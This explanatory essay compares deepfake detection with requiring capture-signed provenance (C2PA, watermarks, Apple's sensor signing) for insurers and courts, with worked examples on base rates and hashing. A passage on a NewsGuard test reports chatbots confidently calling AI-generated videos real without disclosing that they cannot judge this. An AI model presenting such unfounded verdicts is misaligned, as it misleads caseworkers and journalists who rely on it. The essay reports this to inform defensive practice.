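# Detecting fakes or requiring authenticated evidence: how institutions should choose

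## What detecting a fake and authenticating a record each involve

Courts, insurers, passport offices, banks and newsrooms use photographs, video, audio and documents to decide what happened or who somebody is. Generative AI, software that produces new images, sound or text on request, now lets almost anyone fabricate such records cheaply. Images, video, audio or documents that generative AI has made or altered are called synthetic media, and a deepfake is synthetic media that somebody passes off as a genuine record. An institution that wants to keep relying on records can try to detect the fakes, require records that come with proof of their origin, or question the people and examine the devices that the records came from. It can also combine these methods, but people disagree about which one it should rely on most.

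Take a motor insurer. A driver reports that another car ran into the back of theirs, and sends in a phone photograph of a crushed bumper. The photograph may be perfectly genuine. It may also resemble the ones in Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026), a British insurer's account of frauds it had caught: one claimant added damage to the rear of a vehicle in Photoshop, and in another case the same damaged car turned up with a different number plate so that somebody could claim twice. (Ordinary photo editing is not generative AI, but the claims handler has the same problem either way.)

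The handler can check the pixels for signs that the image is synthetic. The handler can also check whether the file carries proof of origin, such as a cryptographic record that a particular phone took the picture on a particular day. Or the handler can look beyond the file by ringing the driver, asking for more pictures, sending an engineer to look at the bumper, or examining the phone.

Looking closely at the photograph is a poor substitute for any of these. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to sort twenty-eight images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall and no better than chance on images. Legal training did not help, and participants'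 confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. The score must depend on which items the researchers chose. Still, Milliman's *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, a consultancy's account of the motor trade, also describes highly trained experts struggling to identify manipulated images.

### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A detector is software that scores how likely a file is to be synthetic. Someone must pick a threshold, the score above which the institution treats a file as suspect. At that threshold, the detection rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine files that it flags.

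The same detection software makes different errors depending on the threshold the insurer chooses. Suppose it gives two fake photographs scores of 90 and 40, gives two genuine ones 60 and 20, and flags any score above the threshold. At a threshold of 50, it catches one fake and wrongly flags one genuine photograph. At 30, it catches both fakes, still with one false alarm. At 70, it raises no false alarms but still misses one fake.

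Researchers often want a single figure that does not depend on that choice, and they usually use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine item. The four photographs make four such pairs, and the detector ranks three of them correctly, so its AUROC is 75%. It gets one pair wrong because the fake scored 40 and the genuine item 60. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a claims handler cannot use it to work out how many honest customers will be wrongly flagged.

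That number depends on the false alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of submitted items that are fake. Suppose one in a hundred of 10,000 claim photographs is fake, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine photographs, so only about 15% of the flagged photographs are fake. If one photograph in five were fake, the same detector at the same threshold would flag 1,800 fakes and 400 genuine photographs, and about 82% of the flagged photographs would be fake. With base rate b, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the share of flagged items that are fake is db / (db + f(1 − b)).

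Base rates for fakes are hard to find. Admiral detected £86.8 million of fraudulent motor, home and travel claims in 2025, up 71% on the year before, but that total covers fraud of every kind and rose partly because the company had improved its detection. Courts have even less data. In a January 2026 survey of US federal judges, 15 of the 929 who answered said a litigant had challenged a photograph or recording before them as a deepfake. The survey appears in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence. It covers only accusations, so some of the challenged items may have been genuine, and any fake that nobody challenged is missing.

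A raw score is therefore easy to misread. The same papers reproduce a *Legal Intelligencer* article criticizing detectors that report, say, an "86% likelihood" of a deepfake without checking whether file compression or odd lighting produced the result. The meaning of a score also depends on how common fakes are. If the maker calibrated the score on a collection in which half the files were fake, a score of 86% corresponds to a probability of roughly 6% among claims of which one in a hundred is fake, other things being equal. Detection rates can also drop when a new generator appears.

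### Hashes, signatures, certificates and timestamps

Proof of origin depends on provenance, a record of where a file came from and what was done to it, rather than on how the picture looks. The tools for protecting such a record are much older than deepfakes.

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one pixel gives a different one, and with a sound method nobody can in practice make a different file with the same hash. Matching hashes can therefore show that two copies are identical, but not that either is genuine, since a fake has a hash too. Keeping a list of the hashes of known fakes does not help much either. Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner whose *Forbes* article is also in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, points out that such lists work for abuse images because people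 share the same file thousands of times, whereas every request to an image generator can produce a new image.

A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a particular key. The phone keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and the phone's maker publishes a matching public key. The phone calculates a signature from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but nobody can produce a matching signature without the private key. If the driver edits the image of the bumper after the phone signs it, the hash changes and the check fails.

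A public key is only a number, so the insurer also needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation the insurer already trusts, that the key belongs to a certain maker or device. A timestamp is a signed statement from an outside service that it received a given hash at a given time, which stops the driver from backdating a picture by changing the phone's clock. The timestamp shows that the file existed by then, but the collision could have happened at any earlier time.

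In capture-time signing, a device signs a recording at the moment it makes it. The best-known standard for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and shares its name. Users see these records as Content Credentials, which can include the device, the time and later edits. Authenticated evidence is a broader category that covers any record whose origin and integrity somebody vouches for through a signature, a certificate or a controlled method of capture. A photograph of the bumper taken by the insurer's own engineer is authenticated evidence, although it involves no cryptography. Even a flawless signature does not establish that the damage came from the accident in the claim.

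### Questioning the source, and the legal vocabulary

An examiner with access to the phone can check far more than the file itself. Daniel describes checking whether a photograph sits in the camera roll among thousands of others, with consistent creation times, location data and file names, and whether a screenshot of a threatening message matches an entry in the phone's message database. Without the device, an examiner may still be able to check the chain of custody, which documents who held an item and what they did to it, from creation to use. A gap in the chain means somebody could have changed the item during that period, but does not show that the item is false.

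Courts have turned this kind of questioning into rules. The party offering an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party contesting it is its opponent. To a lawyer, authentication means showing that an item is what its proponent says it is, which may or may not involve the cryptography described above. Rule 901(a), as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), requires the proponent to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is, and the rule's first example of such evidence is testimony from a witness who knows. Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, separates what facts the proponent must support from how the proponent must support them. The facts to be supported depend on what the proponent claims the item is. For example, the doctored bumper picture would be authentic if a prosecutor trying the driver for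 fraud offered it as "the image the defendant sent to the insurer".

Authentication is a condition of admissibility, as the official comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules* explains for that state's version of the rule. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury sees an item at all. Weight is how far the jury then believes the item. In *State v. Amyda*, a 2026 Iowa appeal, the defendant in a sexual abuse case said that a video of the act might be a deepfake but pointed to no evidence for this. The appeal court held that the judge had rightly admitted the video on circumstantial evidence. It treated the deepfake theory as a matter of weight, so the defendant had been free to argue it to the jury.

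The burden of proof also has two parts. The burden of production requires a party to offer some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion requires a party to convince the decision-maker of it. How much is enough depends on the standard, and *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the two that matter here. Under "sufficient to support a finding", the judge need only think that a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. Under a preponderance of the evidence, the judge must personally find it more likely than not that the item is genuine. A draft amendment, Rule 901(c), would use both. The opponent would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item, and the proponent would then have to persuade the judge by a preponderance that it was authentic. In May 2026 the committee deferred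 the deepfake problem for further study.

The reason for placing any burden on the opponent is that people also lie about genuine records. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) uses the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake when people know that fakes are common. This advantage grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises the Council's guidance, which treats false accusations of fakery, or the "deepfake defence", as a separate risk from fake exhibits. People seem vulnerable to both, since Wang, Cerrone and Sevier's participants were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio and too ready to reject genuine video and text.

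### Who decides how a record is made

The insurer in the bumper case can tell the claimant what to send, which a court usually can't do. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's advice to the industry, suggests requiring several photographs from different angles and distances, with an object in the frame to show scale, and asking for native files, the files as the device first saved them. An insurer could go further and accept only pictures taken inside its own app. A passport office could take the applicant's photograph itself, and a bank could insist on a live video call. In each case, the person knows before the picture or video is taken that an institution will rely on it.

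Newsrooms and courts mostly receive records made before anyone knew they would matter, such as a bystander's video of an assault or footage from a shop camera that runs all night. In Chesney and Citron's account, journalists who get a video of a newsworthy event from a stranger have to choose between publishing a possible fake and withholding a real story. A judge can order a witness to testify or a party to hand over a phone, but no order can make a phone sign a video it recorded last year. Daniel reckons that the vast majority of photographs now submitted as evidence carry no provenance data.

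Institutions can set requirements for how some records are made but not others, and most handle both kinds. Admiral rejected one injury claim because dashcam footage showed that nobody had been in the car, and no insurer had dictated how that camera should work. Police forces, by contrast, choose their body cameras long before any trial. An institution that requires authentication also needs a fallback for honest people whose records have none, such as a driver whose old phone cannot sign anything.

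People who favor continued investment in detection argue that most records will still arrive without proof of origin, so institutions will have to examine the files themselves. They add that the sender doesn't have to do anything for a detector to work, and that detectors can help a small team of investigators find the files most worth their time.

Advocates of requiring authenticated records argue that detectors must keep up with every new generator, while better fakes don't make a valid signature easier to forge. Institutions should therefore ask for recordings signed at capture, or made under their own control, whenever they can.

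The remaining camp would rely on questioning the source. Edward Cheng, a law professor whose essay is among the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules papers, argues that once convincing fakes are common, trust in a recording can come only from whoever presents it. In his view, courts can already test that person adequately through cross-examination, expert evidence and, occasionally, a warning to the jury.

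## The case for continuing to detect fakes

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a 2025 California case, the plaintiffs submitted two videos that supposedly showed Geri Haas speaking. The judge compared them with another video of Haas and concluded that generative AI had produced both. In the ruling, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules papers quote, the judge described figures who spoke in a monotone, did not pause where a person would, and moved their mouths out of sync with the words. The judge dismissed the case as a sanction. The judge remained suspicious of other exhibits but said the court lacked the time, funding and expertise to analyze them.

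People who favor detection want software to fill that gap. Asking for a signature would not have settled whether the videos were fake, since most genuine videos don't have one either. A detector can examine a photograph from 2009 or a clip from an anonymous source, which nobody can go back and sign, and the sender doesn't have to buy a new phone or give a name. Detectors can still harm honest people by wrongly flagging them, so the claim that detection places no burden on them depends on a low false alarm rate.

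Detection also works on live calls, where there may be no file to authenticate. Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* is an interview with Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher whose company, GetReal, sells detection software. Farid expects detectors to become reliable on live calls before they do on files. An impostor on a call has to generate every frame in real time, whereas someone faking a file can work on it all day. The software can also take five seconds to collect hundreds of frames from a call.

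### From traces to a score

*Mendones* was an easy case, but in harder ones a detector has to find traces that a judge would miss. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes how research programs at DARPA, the US military's research agency, sorted these traces into digital, physical and semantic ones. The process that made the file leaves digital traces, such as signs of compression, the faint noise of a particular camera sensor, or unusual fine detail. Physical traces are violations of the laws of physics, such as shadows that point the wrong way. Semantic traces are contradictions in what the picture shows, such as snow on the ground in a photograph supposedly taken in July.

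Many image generators first make a small, compressed version of a picture, which a decoder expands to full size. The decoder applies the same arithmetic all over the image and can leave a faint, regular pattern in neighboring pixels. People can't see this pattern, but when software breaks the picture into coarse and fine waves, it stands out at particular frequencies. Different decoders leave different patterns, so the pattern can identify which generator made the picture.

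Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a detector that their company, BitMind, sells. They suspect that it relies partly on these fingerprints, because it had the most trouble with a generator that draws pixels directly, without such a decoder. They admit that the rule has exceptions.

Video offers further traces. A generator may get each frame right but let a face or an earring change shape from one frame to the next, so BitMind's video detectors examine short runs of frames together. Software can also compare the sounds on a recording with the shape of the mouth, which should close on a "p" or a "b". For cloned voices, *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026) lists pitch, intonation and speaking rate among the features that examiners compare with real human speech.

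Developers create most of these tests by training a neural network. They collect files labeled genuine or synthetic and adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels. They usually start with a network that has already learned to represent images in general. BitMind's image detector combines four such networks with different designs and earlier training, in the hope that a quirk that causes errors in one will not affect the rest.

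Each network produces one number for "real" and another for "fake", and the margin is the "fake" number minus the "real" number. The detector averages the margins of two of the networks, then averages the result with the margins of the other two. If the four margins are 1.2, 2.4, 1.5 and 2.1, the first two average 1.8, and the average of 1.8, 1.5 and 2.1 is also 1.8. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−m) turns a margin m into a score between 0 and 1, so a margin of 1.8 gives a score of 0.86.

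A caseworker might read this score as "86% likely fake", although nobody has checked whether 86 of every 100 files with that score are fake. Developers can calibrate scores by adjusting them to match observed frequencies, but BitMind does not.

BitMind's default threshold is 0.5, but an insurer would do better to set its own. It could take, say, 10,000 old claim photographs that it has good reason to trust, run them through the detector, and choose the score that only 100 of them exceed. That gives a false alarm rate of about 1% on similar photographs. The insurer could then run known fakes through the detector to measure its detection rate at that threshold. Those fakes should include partly altered pictures, such as a real car with an invented dent, because Miyachi and Uys found that, at the default threshold, the detector missed many images in which a generator had filled in only one region,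 even though it generally scored them higher than genuine ones.

The claims handler sees only the photograph, a score and perhaps a warning label, and has to decide whether to pay, ring the driver or call in an investigator. Farid considers low false alarm rates the hardest thing to achieve. He says that if the warnings keep going off for genuine people, users will ignore them as they ignore car alarms.

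### Keeping up with new generators

Developers answer the charge that detectors go out of date by retraining them on new generators, much as antivirus companies keep adding new viruses.

The simplest way to keep up with new generators is to train a new detector from scratch on all the old and new examples, but Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, point out that this takes more computing with every new generator. Developers may also have only a few examples from a new generator, particularly if its maker keeps the model private. Training the existing detector on the new examples alone takes less computing, but it can make the detector much worse at recognizing fakes from older generators, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. This matters because fraudsters can still use the older generators. Cai,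 Li and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, explain that detectors are especially prone to forgetting because the traces they look for are subtle and often specific to one generator.

One remedy is to keep some old examples and mix them with the new ones. *EvoKnow* (2026) instead freezes the shared part of the detector and adds a small separate component as new generators arrive. Wang and colleagues limit how the weights change. They estimate forgetting, meaning the increase in error on older generators, as ½ wᵀHw, where w is the change in the weights and H describes how steeply the old error rises in each direction. With a single weight, this is half the steepness times the square of the change, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the forgetting. Training therefore penalizes changes in steep directions but lets the detector change a lot in directions where the old error stays flat.

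Their method then blends the weights of the old and new detectors. The derivation suggests giving the old weights a share of (T − 1)/T and the newly trained weights a share of 1/T, where T is the number of batches of generators so far. On the fifth batch, the blend would be four-fifths old and one-fifth new. This approximation assumes the old detector had settled at a low point of its error. To get more from a few new examples, Wang and colleagues also train on progressively harder altered copies of them.

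*IncrementDET* (2026) presents a detector for AI-generated music that can add a new generator from only 25 tracks, without storing any from earlier generators. Cai and colleagues add that the final step, which turns traces into a verdict, can go wrong even if the detector still picks up the traces, so they readjust that step after every update. An insurer would be wise to recheck its threshold after an update too, since the same photograph may get a different score.

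To find new generators, BitMind relies on a competition on Bittensor, a network that pays its participants in cryptocurrency. Some participants supply synthetic media and earn more when it fools the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and the best one in each round wins the whole prize and becomes the basis for BitMind's product. New material enters the competition about every four hours. Each version BitMind releases is frozen, but Miyachi and Uys say its training data are days rather than years old. Their newer versions outperformed older ones on media from recent generators, which is to be expected because they had trained on output from those generators.

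Retraining still leaves a gap between a generator's release and the first detector update that covers it. The generator's maker can close that gap by delaying the release until detectors are available. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI*, Nvidia did this with its image generator StyleGAN3, releasing it on the same day as the detectors.

### Hidden watermarks

AI companies can help more directly by putting a hidden watermark in everything their generators make. In an image, the watermark is a pattern of changes too faint for people to notice, but the company's own tool can find it. The tool therefore doesn't have to rely on traces the generator leaves by accident.

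Text can carry a watermark too. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, explains that a language model chooses each word from several possibilities, and that the company running the model can use a secret key to make it choose some words slightly more often. Anyone with the key can check a long enough passage for this pattern. The method works less well on computer code because there are fewer ways to write the same thing.

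The most prominent watermarking system is Google's SynthID. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it had marked more than 100 billion pieces of content. Nvidia, OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao have signed up, and Google now lists Apple as a partner. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI will combine SynthID with C2PA's signed records, because the records can hold more information but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

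Anyone can upload an image or video to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask whether AI made it. EBU Spotlight, a guide for newsrooms from the European Broadcasting Union, adds that Google has a separate dashboard for early testers and fact-checking journalists, and that OpenAI released a similar tool in 2026. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, the chatbot checks for a watermark and also uses "its own reasoning". A journalist needs to know which of the two produced the answer, since a watermark match is much better evidence than the chatbot's own assessment.

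*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test of whether chatbots can recognize AI-generated video, run by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Analysts used OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to make 20 videos of false news stories, then removed the visible Sora logo with a free online tool. They uploaded each video to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", for a total of 40 prompts per chatbot. Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 95% of them, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%, with refusals to answer counted as failures. When the logo was left visible, the failure rates fell to 30%, 7.5% and zero.

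Gemini did much better on images from Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro. It identified all five that NewsGuard tested, even with the visible marks removed, presumably because the hidden SynthID watermark remained. Five images are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the false alarm rate is unknown because the published results include no genuine videos. The Sora results are also a poor guide to how well purpose-built detectors work. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. The chatbots rarely disclosed this limitation, and some confidently described fake videos as real. A caseworker who checks a suspicious video with a general chatbot could easily become more confident that a fake is real.

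Watermarks help only if generators add them, and the European Union now requires this. Article 50(2) of its AI Act obliges providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied from August 2, 2026 to systems placed on the market on or after that date, and older systems had until December 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the later date comes from amendments the EU published in July.

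A fraudster can still choose a generator that adds no watermark, perhaps by running an open model at home, or try one of the tools that claim to remove SynthID. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a file is genuine. A watermark can also mislead. Masnick worries that people will treat any use of AI as cheating, and notes that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, watermarks even text that its model has only translated or tidied up. An honest driver who had Claude translate an accident statement could end up with a watermarked document, so an insurer should treat the watermark as a reason to ask what the AI did.

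### Giving reasons for a score

Even an accurate score may be of little use to a judge if it comes without reasons. Zotovic and colleagues, whose article gives the "86% likelihood" example, contrast such scores with ordinary digital forensics. If a computer's history shows that an illicit website opened right after the user's email, an examiner might say that the user probably clicked a link in a message, but would also consider a malicious pop-up or an advertisement that loaded by itself.

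In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, and judges consider whether others can test a method and whether it has a known error rate. An expert who relies on a secret commercial detector may struggle to show either.

In court, Farid says which artifacts his team looked for and that they found them. He does not cite a score or say that a file is fake "because the computer told me so". His team looks for traces that appear across many generators and that they expect to survive compression and resizing, and builds a specific test for each one. The other side can ask whether something innocent could have caused the same artifact. An examiner could check by running the same test on genuine videos from the same model of phone, after sending them through the same messaging app.

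Zotovic and colleagues would add a manual examination of the file's metadata and raw bytes, which may reveal the software that saved it or signs of later changes. They prefer these methods partly because another examiner can repeat them and should get the same result. Detector results are harder to repeat because a retrained version may give a different result for the same file. Keeping dated versions, as BitMind does, would at least let a second examiner run the same software.

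File examination can also defend a genuine recording. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a 2026 federal case in Nevada, a man suing a casino claimed that someone had used deepfake technology to add speech he never uttered to footage of his encounter with security, and he pointed to a jolt in the surveillance video. The casino's side submitted a forensic analyst's report that its files were authentic, and the police swore that they had no means of adding anything to their body camera footage. The man offered no rebuttal, and the judge, who also watched the surveillance footage, rejected the claim.

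These answers are fairly convincing when an expert has time to work on a disputed file, but less so as generators improve and leave fewer visible mistakes. Farid no longer trusts his eyes to verify images and video, according to WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). Metadata is often missing or easy to change, and the examiner will sometimes need the phone as well as the file.

An insurer can't hire a forensic expert for every claim for a dented bumper. It can reasonably use a detector's score, even without an explanation, to decide which claims deserve a closer look, as long as it doesn't reject a claim on the score alone. A driver can't dispute a score of "86%", but can respond if the insurer says that the same damaged car appeared in another claim under a different number plate.

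## The case for requiring recordings signed at capture

People who want institutions to ask for recordings signed at capture argue that signature checks, unlike detectors, don't have to keep up with new image generators. A detector has to cope with generators that did not exist when its developers last trained it. The result of a signature check doesn't depend on what the picture looks like, so a more convincing fake is no more likely to pass. To get a false photograph signed, someone needs the private key or a way to make a phone sign the wrong thing, and a better image generator provides neither.

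*Content Credentials* (2025), an information sheet from the NSA and security agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain, describes detection as a passive approach and a permanent game of cat and mouse. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report by a Microsoft team, adds that a more accurate detector's remaining mistakes can be more harmful because people will trust it more.

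Signatures can also protect genuine records. If an opponent claims that a real photograph is a deepfake, a detector can only score it as unlikely to be fake, and the opponent can reply that the fake was good enough to fool the detector. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy answer to that accusation. They work at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, so they have a stake in signing, although much of their report is about ways to defeat it.

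The mathematics behind the signatures must also remain secure. C2PA's security notes exclude attacks by quantum computers, and a working attack could force manufacturers to replace the signature method in every device. That would be a serious disruption, but progress in image generation would not cause it.

### From the sensor to a signed file

Suppose the driver with the crushed bumper has a phone that follows the C2PA standard. The phone's camera sensor measures brightness at millions of points. Each point usually records only red, green or blue, so software fills in the missing colors, corrects the shading that the lens causes, and compresses the result into a JPEG file.

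The phone then calculates a hash of the file, which ties the signed record to one exact picture. In a simplified example, the picture has four pixels with brightness values of 52, 107, 200 and 31. The phone multiplies the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, adds the results to get 990, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 20. If somebody brightens the second pixel from 107 to 108, the total becomes 992 and the remainder 22. The signed record still has 20, so the check fails.

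A forger could beat this toy hash by also darkening the first pixel from 52 to 50, which brings the total back to 990. Real hash functions mix the data so thoroughly that nobody knows how to find such a compensating change. SHA-256, a common choice, gives one of 2^256 possible results, and changing a single pixel flips about half of the result's 256 binary digits.

Next, the phone builds a record called a manifest. Version 2.3 of the standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), gives the example of a photograph whose manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the picture such as camera details, the GPS position, a thumbnail and the picture's hash. A claim lists these assertions with a hash of each, and the phone signs the claim with its private key. This one signature covers all the assertions, so changing the GPS position makes the check fail, just as changing a pixel does.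 The phone then puts the manifest inside the JPEG file. The picture's hash excludes that part of the file because the signature doesn't exist yet when the phone computes the hash.

The phone keeps its private key in secure hardware that calculates signatures but doesn't release the key. Young and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because a malicious program could use the hardware to sign a fake without extracting the key. The problem is especially hard on a personal computer, whose owner can usually modify any program. It is easier to address on phones, because Android and iOS can detect whether somebody has removed the system's built-in protections and can produce a cryptographic report that the expected signing program is running without interference. Some high-end cameras also have secure chips. Young and colleagues say that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence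 results without hardware of this kind.

Even a secure chip will sign the wrong picture if somebody swaps the data on its way from the sensor, which is Apple's (2026) criticism of systems that sign only at the end of processing. In Apple's Reference Image mode, introduced in September for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, the sensor itself signs the readings immediately after capture. It starts up in a special mode that prevents its firmware from changing the pixel data. A separate secure processor signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the focal length.

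An Apple reference image starts as a "secure digital negative", which must be processed before anyone can view it. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), Apple develops the negative on its own cloud servers and signs the finished picture. An insurer that accepts the picture therefore trusts both Apple's camera and its processing. Apple promises that even its own staff cannot see the image and that outsiders cannot tell whether two reference images came from the same phone. Some developers questioned how much that anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

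### Timestamps and trust lists

The phone also asks an outside service for a timestamp. The service adds its own signature to the claim, so two parties have now signed it, as C2PA explains. If the phone's certificate expires in 2028 and a court examines the picture in 2031, the timestamp can still show that the phone signed it while the certificate was valid.

Apple's system establishes both the earliest and latest times a photograph could have been taken, whereas an ordinary timestamp establishes only the latest. The phone collects a signed time token from Apple about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the newest one. When the driver takes a photograph, the phone includes that token in the signed data. Nobody could have known the token before Apple issued it, so the signature must be later. The phone then requests a second token. If the tokens show 14:03 and 14:12, the driver took the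 photograph between those times. If the phone had been offline for two days, the window would be much wider.

The insurer also has to decide whose signatures to accept. A certificate authority has signed the phone's certificate, and a higher authority may have signed that authority's certificate. The insurer's software follows this chain until it reaches an authority on the C2PA Trust List. C2PA (2025) describes a separate list for timestamp services. Without such lists, anybody could invent a camera company and give it a certificate. The NSA reports that an early version of the standard wrongly treated certificates that signers had issued to themselves as trusted. C2PA has since fixed this flaw.

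An institution can choose which signers on the list to accept. C2PA's security notes allow for software that recognizes only a small set of sources, so an insurer could accept only recordings from makers whose hardware it considers secure. C2PA now runs a program that certifies products against the standard, and Young and colleagues report that the program also defines security levels for signing certificates. An insurer whose software displays these levels can therefore tell a well-protected phone from a weakly protected one.

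Since version 2.0, C2PA's basic signature has identified a device or a program rather than a person. An insurer may learn which model of phone took a picture, but it learns the name of the person who took it only if someone adds a separate identity statement.

### Edits and the recipient's check

The driver crops out a neighbor's front door before sending the picture, so the phone's manifest no longer matches the file. Editing software that follows the standard adds a second manifest, which refers to the first, records the crop and contains a new hash. The software signs this manifest with its own key. The insurer can then check the picture against the newest manifest and trace its history back to the phone. C2PA says that version 2.3 of the standard gives more detail about changes such as resizing, markup and redaction.

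The insurer now depends on the editing software as well as the phone. If a compromised program added a fake dent but recorded only a crop, both signatures could still be valid. Apple objects to C2PA's approach partly because a viewer cannot detect such a failure. As a partial remedy, Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools show a thumbnail of the earlier picture and mark the area that changed. A claims handler could then see whether an edit touched the bumper or only the background.

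When the file arrives, the insurer's software finds the manifest, verifies the signature and follows the certificate chain to the trust list. It checks the timestamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then calculates the picture's hash and compares it with the signed one. If they differ, the file has changed since the last signature, perhaps only because a messaging app compressed it. The software should ignore any unsigned date in the metadata, because anyone can edit it.

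For now, the software will usually find no manifest. C2PA doesn't prevent anyone from removing one, and honest people can lose it by sending a picture through an app that discards metadata. A hidden watermark can point to a copy of the manifest in a database. Software can also search the database with a fingerprint, a looser kind of hash that stays the same after small changes. The NSA calls this combination Durable Content Credentials.

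A match found in this way may be weak evidence. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, assuming that a secure online service had made and signed the file. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in each of those either the file still carried a valid manifest or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint match alone did not qualify. Young and colleagues would show the weaker results to forensic investigators but generally keep them off public checking tools, where people might trust them too much.

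### What a valid signature establishes

If every check succeeds, the insurer knows that a particular key signed these exact bytes by a certain time. It doesn't know that the accident happened as the driver says, or even that all the signed statements are true, since somebody could have fed the phone a false GPS position before it signed. C2PA gives the example of photographing a high-definition television, which produces a technically valid picture of an event that may never have happened. Developers raised the same problem with Apple's design. A flaw in one Nikon camera also let people obtain valid signatures on images the camera had not taken.

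A signature still prevents the easiest kinds of fraud. The driver can't simply submit an AI-generated picture of a crushed bumper, and a signed photograph from last year's accident would carry last year's timestamp. To commit fraud, the driver would have to find a damaged car, photograph a convincing image on a screen or in print, or attack the phone. A claims handler can make some of these methods harder by asking for another picture from the side.

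### Capture inside an institution's own app

An institution can get some of the same protection without waiting for its customers to buy new phones. Suppose the insurer sends the driver a link to its own app. The app opens the camera, doesn't accept pictures from the phone's gallery, and asks for several views in an order the driver can't predict. It records the time and location, calculates a hash of each picture, and uploads everything immediately. The insurer's server records when the pictures arrived and stores the originals where nobody can edit them, so the insurer controls the chain of custody almost from the start.

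The insurer has to know that the driver is running the real app and not an altered copy that accepts any file. It can use the same reports from Android and iOS that help secure a phone's signing program. These reports make tampering harder, but a determined fraudster may still be able to feed the app false images in place of the camera's own.

The insurer can also keep the signing key on its server. Young and colleagues consider a well-run data center much safer for signing than a device, because the customer doesn't control the machines. But the server's signature covers only what the phone sent, so if the phone sent a fake, the server will sign it.

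This method suits records that people make for the institution, such as pictures of storm damage to a roof. Police can do something similar with their own cameras, and the NSA lists crime scene photography and evidence collection among the uses for credentials added at the sensor. Immediate upload isn't always possible, since somebody filming an attack may have no signal. Young and colleagues argue that secure capture has to be available in places with poor internet access. The app could store the recording and upload it later, but the arrival time logged by the server would then be a much less precise guide to when it was made.

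### Proofs for edited pictures

To check the phone's signature, the insurer needs the original picture, which shows the neighbor's door that was cropped out. Without the original, it has to rely on the editing software's signature to link the two versions. Cryptographic methods can check that link directly.

The simplest way to keep a signature checkable after a picture is cropped is for the phone to hash the picture in pieces. For example, the phone could divide the picture into four tiles, hash each one, and sign a hash of the four results. A driver could then send an insurer only the tile showing the bumper, along with the hashes of the other three. The insurer hashes the tile it received, combines the four hashes and checks the signature without seeing the rest of the picture. The phone should mix a secret random number into each tile's hash, or somebody could guess what a plain hidden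 tile contains and check the guess against its hash. This method works for cropping and blacking out, but not for resizing or brightening, which change every tile.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, can cover those edits too. The driver's software proves that it has an original picture, that the phone's key signed the hash of that picture, and that shrinking the picture by half produces the edited version. The insurer receives the edited version, the signed hash and the proof, but not the original.

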